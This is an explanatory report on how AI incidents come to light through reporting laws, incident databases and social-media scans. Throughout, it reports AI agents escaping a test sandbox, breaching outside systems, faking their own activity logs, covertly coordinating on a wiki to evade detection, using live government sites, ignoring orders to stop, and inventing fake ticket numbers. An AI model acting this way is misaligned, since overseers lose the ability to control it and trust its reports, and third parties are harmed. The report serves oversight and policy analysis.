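Reddit already had a rule against posting personal information. *Reddit apologizes for falsely accusing student of bombings* (Funaro, 2013) quotes the company's admission that it had hoped to avoid a witch hunt and had been wrong. The forum needed a way to withhold a name while somebody checked it. Bellingcat's 2016 report on the brigade did this for many of the soldiers by hiding their names in the public version and giving the full version to the JIT.

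### How courts and human rights bodies took up the method

Official bodies increasingly treat open-source findings as potential evidence. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe devoted a section of a report on MH17 to Bellingcat's investigations. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which sets standards for collecting and handling such material.

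Under the protocol, investigators should save the surrounding page as well as the image, and record the web address, the time of collection and who collected the material. They should also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. A court can use the hash to check that the copy is the one the investigator saved, but not that the original was genuine. Investigators should also consider the risks to witnesses, to people in the images and to themselves.

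The International Criminal Court had used social media video before the protocol existed. In August 2017 it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over the killing of 33 people. The evidence included videos of executions. But a warrant requires less proof than a conviction, and al-Werfalli died in 2021 without facing trial, so no defence lawyer tested the videos in court.

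On 9 July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of MH17, almost 11 years after Higgins located the launcher. The judges could draw on the Dutch judgment and years of official investigation, so their ruling is weak evidence of what public material alone could have proved.

### The inquiries nobody counts

Bellingcat's MH17 investigation became famous partly because it was right. Suppose volunteers start 1,000 inquiries, abandon 900 and publish 100 findings, of which 80 are correct. Their precision is 80%, but only 8% of their inquiries produced a correct answer. If the ten most impressive successes become well known, readers who look only at those will see a perfect record.

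Nobody keeps such a count for open-source investigation, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Counting the known mistakes would not reveal it, because mistakes usually come to light only when someone with better information investigates the same event. In Boston, the police identified the suspects within days. The JIT could check the claims about the four Russian soldiers because it had spent years studying their brigade. A wrong accusation in an obscure case could easily go uncorrected.

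Officials later confirmed several of the MH17 findings, which is better evidence for the method than a single lucky guess would be. But the findings depend on one another and come from one investigation, so they are weak evidence of how often the method works elsewhere. Bellingcat was right about Dubinskiy, but in these cases claims about where a vehicle had been and which unit owned it generally held up better than accusations against individuals. This is probably because many vehicles and places have distinctive features that anyone can compare, while linking a person to an act often requires phone records or witnesses.

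The method is most useful when different people record several public traces of an event and investigators can save them before they disappear. Some AI incidents leave such traces, for example when an agent posts messages on public websites, but a harmful private conversation with a chatbot usually does not. A large set of matching images is also weaker evidence than it was in 2014. The Dutch court considered it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much varied evidence so quickly and consistently, but one person with an image generator can now produce dozens of matching pictures in an afternoon. This makes it more important to trace each picture to a separate witness.

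## What official AI reporting channels require and what reaches them

How much earlier amateurs can detect an AI incident depends on when officials would otherwise learn of it, and officials mostly rely on developers to tell them. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to report some incidents, but they define those incidents narrowly. Many of the cases that became public in 2026 fell outside the definitions or were borderline.

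### Who must report, and how quickly

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says New York's RAISE Act set up an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares these laws with an Illinois law that has the same deadline and starting date as New York's.

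| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of frontier (the most powerful) models | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | Essentially the same as in California |
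| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Start of 2027 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours. That report goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police, and not necessarily to Cal OES.

The EU's phrase "without undue delay" is vague, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines. Companies that sign it commit to submitting a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

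California's definition is the one that mattered most in 2026. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident
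- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the last of these can occur without anyone being harmed, so the law leaves out most near misses. It also leaves out much of what ordinary users encounter. Even a death that followed dangerous advice from a chatbot would probably not count, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it. CalMatters (2025) reports critics' complaints that the law does not cover disinformation, discrimination or the systems governments use to decide who gets benefits.

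### California's form for the public

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to Cal OES through the same mechanism as developers. The reporting section of the law, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the form to have fields for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require a field for when the incident was discovered, so a report could reach Cal OES without the date needed to measure lead time.

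The second question is hard for an outsider to answer. A volunteer who finds strange messages on a public website can describe them but can rarely show that a frontier model caused an injury or deceived its developer.

The law also requires Cal OES to review reports from developers ("shall") but only allows it to review reports from the public ("may").

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites the public to submit reports confidentially through a portal that has been open during 2026. Apparently nobody has published figures on how many members of the public have used it. California's public records law does not apply to the reports, so journalists can't request them under that law. From 2027 Cal OES must produce an annual summary, without names, of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary need not include public tips that staff never reviewed, so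 it may not reveal how many there were.

In the EU, only developers have a duty to report serious incidents. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act, but they are then alleging that a company broke the rules, which is harder to establish than that something went wrong.

### What reached officials in 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in. OpenAI then traced it to its own agents, which had escaped from a security test. On 10 August a deputy director of Cal OES told a state legislative committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

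That reading is plausible but open to argument. The law excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. Cal OES could still be right, because the law also requires the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

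The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't check, because the reports are confidential. If Cal OES had received no reports, that could mean no qualifying incident had occurred or developers had not reported one.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the same breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are less sure, because the breach killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

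A Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems", but said that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The number of formal reports therefore understates how many incidents officials know about.

In other cases, officials depended on what companies chose to tell them. Between May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website. Anthropic itself reported this to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during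 an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has so far clearly met the threshold in the state laws. New York's law would therefore probably not have covered these incidents either, even if it had been in force.

### Slow reports and missing reports

Reports to an official channel can arrive late or never arrive. A shorter deadline only helps with late reports, and it may not help much even with those, because California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident.

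In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. Hoefer writes that the police criticized a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident. Almost all of that delay came before Anthropic detected the tip. Even if the law had covered the incident, cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have saved at most 12 days. Volunteers probably could not have helped, because the tip went to the police, not a public website.

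OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but waited a month to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. An outsider who noticed the breach on the same day as OpenAI and reported it the next day would have given the government about four weeks' more warning.

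Reporting deadlines don't help when the law does not require a report. Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover the agents that took over a German website or several incidents at Anthropic and Meta. When an official body never receives a report, there is no official date to compare with an amateur's, so it makes little sense to quote a lead time in days. Counting how many such incidents amateurs found is more informative. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it.

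Companies also can't see some of the incidents they would have to report. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computer, and the developer has no logs of what it does. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. They argue that reporting duties should extend to others who supply and deploy such models, and warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

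### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, concludes that the current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent experts investigate them, or that other companies learn from them. Its main evidence is how the 2026 incidents came to light. The public learned of them from independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The brief recommends that policymakers:

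1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to attribute agents
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. test "safe harbor" arrangements, which encourage companies to report early and candidly
7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

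The first two would probably have brought the Hugging Face breach within California's law. They would also leave fewer incidents that only outsiders report, but only if developers notice the incidents and comply. The fourth could help volunteers as much as officials, because volunteers who traced agents across public websites mostly could not tell which company was responsible.

As Hoefer describes, a candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to establish. A safe harbor addresses this conflict between candor and legal risk, but protecting companies too broadly could weaken the penalties that give them a reason to be careful.

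None of the seven recommendations creates a channel for the public. More reports from developers would also give officials more to read, and near misses are likely to be much more common than disasters. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, includes how to triage incident information among California's choices in implementing SB 53. If staff struggle to keep up with the reports they must review, they will have little time for public tips they can legally ignore.

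California may soon widen its rules, though the proposed changes are still only recommendations. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting, requiring independent testing at every stage of development, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

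### Federal steps in autumn 2026

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has escaped. According to Hoefer, in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage fast. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the reporting process. The demand seems to rely mainly on political pressure.

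The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under their guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so weakens its operator's restrictions or people's ability to oversee it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

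This definition is much broader than California's. The visa applications look like a control incident, since the model left its practice environment and used a live government system. The Hugging Face breach would presumably count too. The guidance excludes cases caused mainly by an attacker, such as one who hid instructions in text that the agent read, so it largely leaves out misuse.

The guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The guidance also asks them to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, and fix the controls before restarting. If companies follow it, federal officials could learn of many incidents that leave no public trace. But the guidance is voluntary, and companies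 with embarrassing incidents have the most reason not to follow it.

### What officials can do that volunteers cannot

An official body can demand records that a volunteer can only ask for. The EU's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, and sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026, relaying Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The office has had enforcement powers since August. But the companies may have grounds to resist, because lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers the lab incidents at issue (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

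Access that depends on a company's permission is more limited. OpenAI let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face breach, and they published important details about what the agents did. But OpenAI restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. California's attorney general has since announced his own investigation. Holding government office does not guarantee access, however. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail".

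Confidentiality can also bring officials information that volunteers will never see. A developer may tell Cal OES about a security flaw that would be unsafe to publish before it is fixed. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. But secrecy makes it hard to know whether a volunteer found something before officials did. If Cal OES received a confidential report in June and a volunteer published the same finding in July, the volunteer would appear to have been first.

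Officials' greatest potential advantage is the authority to make a company act, but Cal OES has little of it so far. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the office lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. Most violations of SB 53 carry a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The law lets Cal OES pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. If a volunteer reported a runaway agent today, Cal OES could therefore alert other officials but probably couldn't order the developer to switch the agent off.

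## AI incident databases and scans of public posts

Companies report incidents to officials mostly in confidence, so outsiders have to use public lists to learn how often AI systems cause harm. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which software compiles from the news. Both list incidents that are already public. A newer project, the Loss of Control Observatory, searches posts on X and could in principle find incidents before the press does.

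### How an event gets into the AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor began work on the database in late 2018. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had a shared record of what had gone wrong. The database was meant to help engineers learn from past failures, which doesn't require detecting them quickly.

Contributors send reports through a web form, and an editor reviews each one and adds it to an existing incident or creates a new one. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Mengesha and colleagues report that by mid-2026 the database had 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors.

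The work is less widely distributed than those numbers suggest. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had each sent hundreds of reports while most had sent only one, and that the top submitters were current or former editors. The number of named contributors has also grown slowly, from the 96 thanked two years earlier in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out in its *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* that the work depends on volunteers and irregular donations.

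Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about, though some set up keyword alerts, so a journalist has usually found the incident first. The database also only accepts incidents that somebody has already reported elsewhere, except for "variants", which closely resemble a listed incident. It can therefore almost never be the first public source, but it could still inform a regulator who missed the original story.

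The editors' review adds a further delay. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) found that most full reports in the review queue were one to two weeks old. Those reports were still waiting, so their total wait was longer, though the queue may move faster now. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, or about 49 a month.

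### How the OECD's monitor reads the news

The OECD's monitor is faster because no editor reviews the entries. Language models pick out events that look like incidents or hazards, then classify each news article about an event separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, which the software chooses by each outlet's rank in its country. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

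The software runs every day on events from one to four days earlier, so an incident can appear within days of the first news story. But the OECD warns that articles published after those four days are likely to become a separate event. Coverage of a serious incident often continues for months as lawsuits and articles about wider trends appear, so one incident can easily become several entries.

In mid-2026 the OECD monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. By the end of October the OECD put the total at about 18,712. Duplicates probably account for much of the difference between the monitor and the database. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed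 duplicates and articles about general trends, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to show a trend.

The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but its count of entries can differ from the number of harms by a factor of thousands. Two of its 12 matching entries for 2025 covered broad findings, such as OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Those two entries raised the estimated number of harms that year from a handful to between 10,014 and 110,025.

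### Three entries for one wiki

The case of the OpenAI agents that covered a German programming wiki with messages is a good test of data quality, because other sources give precise dates. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries on the case: *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*. The AI Incident Database has one, *Incident 1668*.

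| Entry | Date given | Scale | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "to Evade Detection" | "starting May 2023" | over 15,000 edits | reputational |
| OECD, "for Covert Coordination" | "In spring 2024" | over 15,000 edits | reputational |
| OECD, "Unauthorized Takeover" | none | more than 18,000 messages | reputational, economic or property |
| AI Incident Database, 1668 | 24 May 2026 | thousands of edits | harm to the wiki, website operators and "information integrity" |

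The date in the AI Incident Database is correct. According to the programmer Simon Willison's summary of the researchers' timeline, agents started posting on the wiki on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Both of the OECD's dated summaries therefore give the wrong year, one off by three years and the other by two. The Reuters headline gave the date as "this spring", so the model that wrote the summaries may have guessed the year.

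The machine-written explanation in the "Unauthorized Takeover" entry describes the wiki as "critical online infrastructure", although Willison calls it dormant. That label could mislead a researcher counting serious incidents as the EU's AI Act defines them. The entry also combines the wiki with the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI told Reuters the two were unrelated. Two other OECD entries, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) and *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), also include the Hugging Face breach.

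The AI Incident Database's entry is more careful. It attributes the claims to the researchers and includes OpenAI's objection to calling the activity hacking. But its human editors also made a mistake by listing the wiki, which they list as one of the parties harmed, as one of the AI systems involved.

These errors can distort measurements of lead time. The researchers told Reuters that they had uncovered the activity in late August 2026, about three months after it began. With the start date from the entry that gives May 2023, the delay would be more than three years. We can't tell from one case how often the monitor's dates are wrong, but it is reason enough to check them against the original articles before using them.

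The monitor can also undercount incidents. It has three entries for one wiki but only one, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for the Loss of Control Observatory's finding of more than 300 incidents in July.

### Why the news favours dramatic harms

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its listing in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize that an AI system caused it, keep a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If a harm had a 90% chance of passing each step, it would have a 53% chance of being listed. With a 50% chance at each step, that would fall to 1.6%.

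When a US chatbot gives a shocking answer that goes viral, the incident passes most of these steps easily. The opposite case is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. The people it rejects may not know that software made the decision, and each has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer or to interest a reporter. The company may replace the model without anyone ever describing the pattern.

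The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. This is poor evidence that AI is becoming safer, because the share also falls when journalists write more about AI products and stock prices.

Companies could fill many of the gaps, and McGregor had hoped they would, but after eight years they have not contributed on the scale he wanted. He blames the same legal risk that discourages candid reports to officials. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information, though not labeled as harm.

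### How researchers found 698 incidents on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to find incidents without relying on news reports. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts in which users shared conversations with AI systems that had misbehaved. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer wants. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only contrary to the user's wishes, and called all of it "scheming-related".

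The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word or phrase suggesting misbehaviour ("lie", "without asking") or alarm ("yikes"), and include either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The researchers then narrowed the results in stages.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Passed a first screen by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
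| Scored at least 5 out of 9 from a stronger model | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The model used for the first screen had instructions to keep borderline posts. The stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also read the screenshots and had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A post scores 2 if it makes a claim without evidence. It scores 4 if it has evidence of unusual behaviour but an innocent explanation remains plausible. It scores 5 if scheming-related behaviour is the likelier explanation, even if the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. A 7 requires evidence that would concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 requires unambiguous proof of serious scheming.

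Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum qualifying score of 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that publicly shamed a volunteer programmer for rejecting its code. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, so the total depends heavily on how the model separates a 4 from a 5 and a 5 from a 6.

One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, and another deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work. But most of the 698 incidents did little harm or caused damage that users could easily repair, so many were near misses or flaws and would not count as AI incidents under a definition that requires harm.

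Removing duplicates was essential because one story about an agent deleting emails accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Software first grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and action within 60 days. The study describes the last step, a review of every group of three or more posts, as manual, but also lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

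That review made at least one clear mistake. It counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five separate incidents, although two were later reports of events already covered and one was a round-up of failures in several products. The study also cites a Fortune story about what appears to be one of the same events, published in July 2025, almost three months before the search period began. The mistake adds only a few incidents to the total, but it shows that the study dates an incident by when somebody posted about it, which can be long after it happened.

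### What a test on 52 posts can show

To choose a model for the scoring, the researchers picked 52 posts, some with scheming-related behaviour and some without. Two experts scored each post, and the researchers compared the scores using a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It squares the differences between ratings, so a disagreement of three points counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each, and Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77.

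This does not show that the model is better than an expert. The researchers compared the experts with each other, but compared the model with a consensus that was usually the average of both experts' scores. Averaging reduces individual differences, so a third expert might also have agreed more closely with the consensus than the first two did with each other. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also tends to inflate the winner's score.

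The test also can't show how many of the 895 posts were false alarms. Real cases were common among the posts the researchers picked but very rare among the 183,420 the model scored. If the model wrongly gave a 5 or more to 1 in 400 of those posts, about 460 of the 895 would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error rate that low. Having experts check a random 100 of the 895 would have given a much better estimate of the share that were real cases.

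Sensitivity is just as uncertain, because the study does not report a check of the 3.2 million posts that the first model discarded.

### The rise from 65 to 319 a month

The study found 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts with a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. The increase in incidents is far too large to be random variation.

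The comparison makes it less likely that people were just posting more about AI misbehaving, but other explanations remain. Users may have learned to attach better screenshots, which would raise their scores. People also started using agents much more. OpenClaw, a popular free framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and the major companies released several new coding models during the study. Agents can take actions such as deleting files, so their users have more to report than chatbot users do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these causes from a change in how the models behave.

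### Whether the scan was early

According to the study, incident databases can take days, weeks or months to add a report, and EU rules give companies 2 to 15 days to report an incident. Public posts could provide a signal "potentially within minutes", which would be fast enough for a government to restrict a dangerous model before it did more harm.

The study does not show whether the scan detected incidents before anyone else, because it never compares the date the scan flagged a post with the date the developer, an official body or the press learned of the event. The method it describes also could not have detected the early incidents promptly. The final scores came from Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, so a post from October 2025 could not have received one until at least three months later. An earlier version of the scan may have flagged some posts sooner, but the study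 does not give those dates.

The scan found some of the most serious incidents in the study only after the company involved or the press knew about them. Amazon presumably noticed the 13-hour outage at its cloud service at once, and Reuters had already covered a lawsuit over a murder-suicide.

A fast scan also can't shorten the time before a user posts. In one incident, xAI's chatbot Grok spent months inventing review queues and ticket numbers for a user's suggested edits to the company's online encyclopedia. Even software that found the user's complaint within a minute would have detected the incident months after it began.

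The study reports that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the incidents the scan found, though it gives no number. Many were probably too minor for the database, but a regulator could still learn from 30 user reports of the same agent ignoring orders to stop. To test whether a regulator would learn of problems sooner from the scan than from companies' disclosures, the Centre could publish when its software flags each post and later compare those times with the disclosures.

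### Fakes, malfunctions and missing users

Screenshots are easy to fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to exclude jokes, scams and advertising and to judge whether the evidence was plausible, but a good fake could pass that check. They recommend giving priority to links that open the conversation on the chatbot company's own site, where a user can't edit it. But many of the incidents involved coding agents, which people usually document with screenshots. The researchers also suggest contacting the people who posted. They compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines. Any one of those reports may be wrong, but a cluster of them can still justify an investigation.

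Scheming is also hard to tell from a malfunction, since an agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood its instructions. The researchers prompted the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they concede that the most harmful cases could have been errors. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a study of scheming but matters less for detecting AI incidents, because the user has lost the folder either way. It still affects the response, because a developer would fix a misunderstanding differently from deliberate deception.

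The data come from one platform, whose users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts. Harms to patients, pupils or people applying for benefits are much less likely to appear there, and employees often can't share what happened at work. The researchers propose adding Reddit and GitHub, but both also have many technical users, so this would only partly help.

Finally, the study has no denominator, because only developers know how many times people used these systems without trouble. The researchers reply that they can still follow trends and look for sudden spikes. A spike is a useful reason to investigate, but a trend over several months has the same problem as a total, because the number of users changes too.

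### The observatory in summer 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the prototype and continues to fund the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. In August 2026 the observatory reported 306 incidents for July, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). Its total had reached 1,664, although press reports differ on whether this covers only 2026. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that a growing proportion involved more severe deception, though most had not caused significant harm.

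Headlines about incidents nearly doubling in a month are misleading without the earlier figures. The study found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 a day in July, so the rate had roughly halved by June and then returned to its March level. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written news item, reports a record 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, only slightly higher than in March. Incidents grew by about 47% a month during the study, and at that rate July would have had roughly 1,900. The observatory may have changed its search or scoring since March, which would make the figures impossible to compare.

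Developers see far more incidents than any scan of public posts detects. Parekh's *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (September 2026) quoted an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these probably happened inside the companies and left nothing for an outsider to find.

The government funding also makes it harder to say whether amateurs or officials detect an incident first, as with WHO's use of informal outbreak reports. Users on X notice the problem, paid researchers and software filter the posts, and an official body funds the work. If the institute sees the observatory's data as they arrive, it could learn of an incident from an amateur's post within hours, well before the developer reports it.

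### Separating growth in harm from growth in use

Mengesha and colleagues, who include Mylius from the scheming study, propose a way to interpret rising counts. An analyst defines exactly which harm to count, among whom and over what period. For two successive periods, the analyst then estimates the total harm *H* and the exposure *E*, which is the number of opportunities for that harm to occur. Dividing *H* by *E* gives the harm per use.

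If use and harm per use are both rising, the problem is "escalating". If use is rising but harm per use is falling, it is "mitigating", though total harm may still grow. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each use does more harm, and "receding" if use and harm per use are both falling. When the evidence is too weak to tell, the analyst should leave it unclassified.

The table shows two of their US examples, comparing 2024 with 2025.

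| | Harm | Exposure | Harm per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and self-harm | 2.4 million to 4 million conversations with an unsafe response | 4 million to 12 million conversations about suicide or self-harm | 60% to 33% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 537 to 1,021 crashes | 57 million to 187 million miles | 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles |

The vehicles and the chatbots both come out as mitigating, but the chatbot result is less certain. To reflect uncertainty, the analyst decides how far off each estimate could be, and a computer draws many random values within those ranges. For the vehicles, 91% of the draws were mitigating. For the chatbots, 59% were mitigating, 32% were unclassifiable and 10% were escalating.

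The vehicle result is more reliable because companies must report such crashes to a US regulator. For the chatbot result, Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's own figures to every company's chatbots. They estimated the number of unsafe conversations by multiplying the number of conversations about self-harm by the share of unsafe responses that OpenAI had published for its models. Harm per use falls in their estimate because OpenAI reported that its models had improved. The incident databases supplied only a minimum, which was far too low to affect the result.

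The same method requires data on how much people use AI agents, which the observatory's figures lack. If people used agents five times as much in March 2026 as in October 2025, a 4.9-fold rise in incidents would mean that agents were no more likely to misbehave. If use had only doubled, each use would have become about two and a half times as risky. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because constant biases cancel out, but the biases are constant only if people's posting habits on X stay the same.

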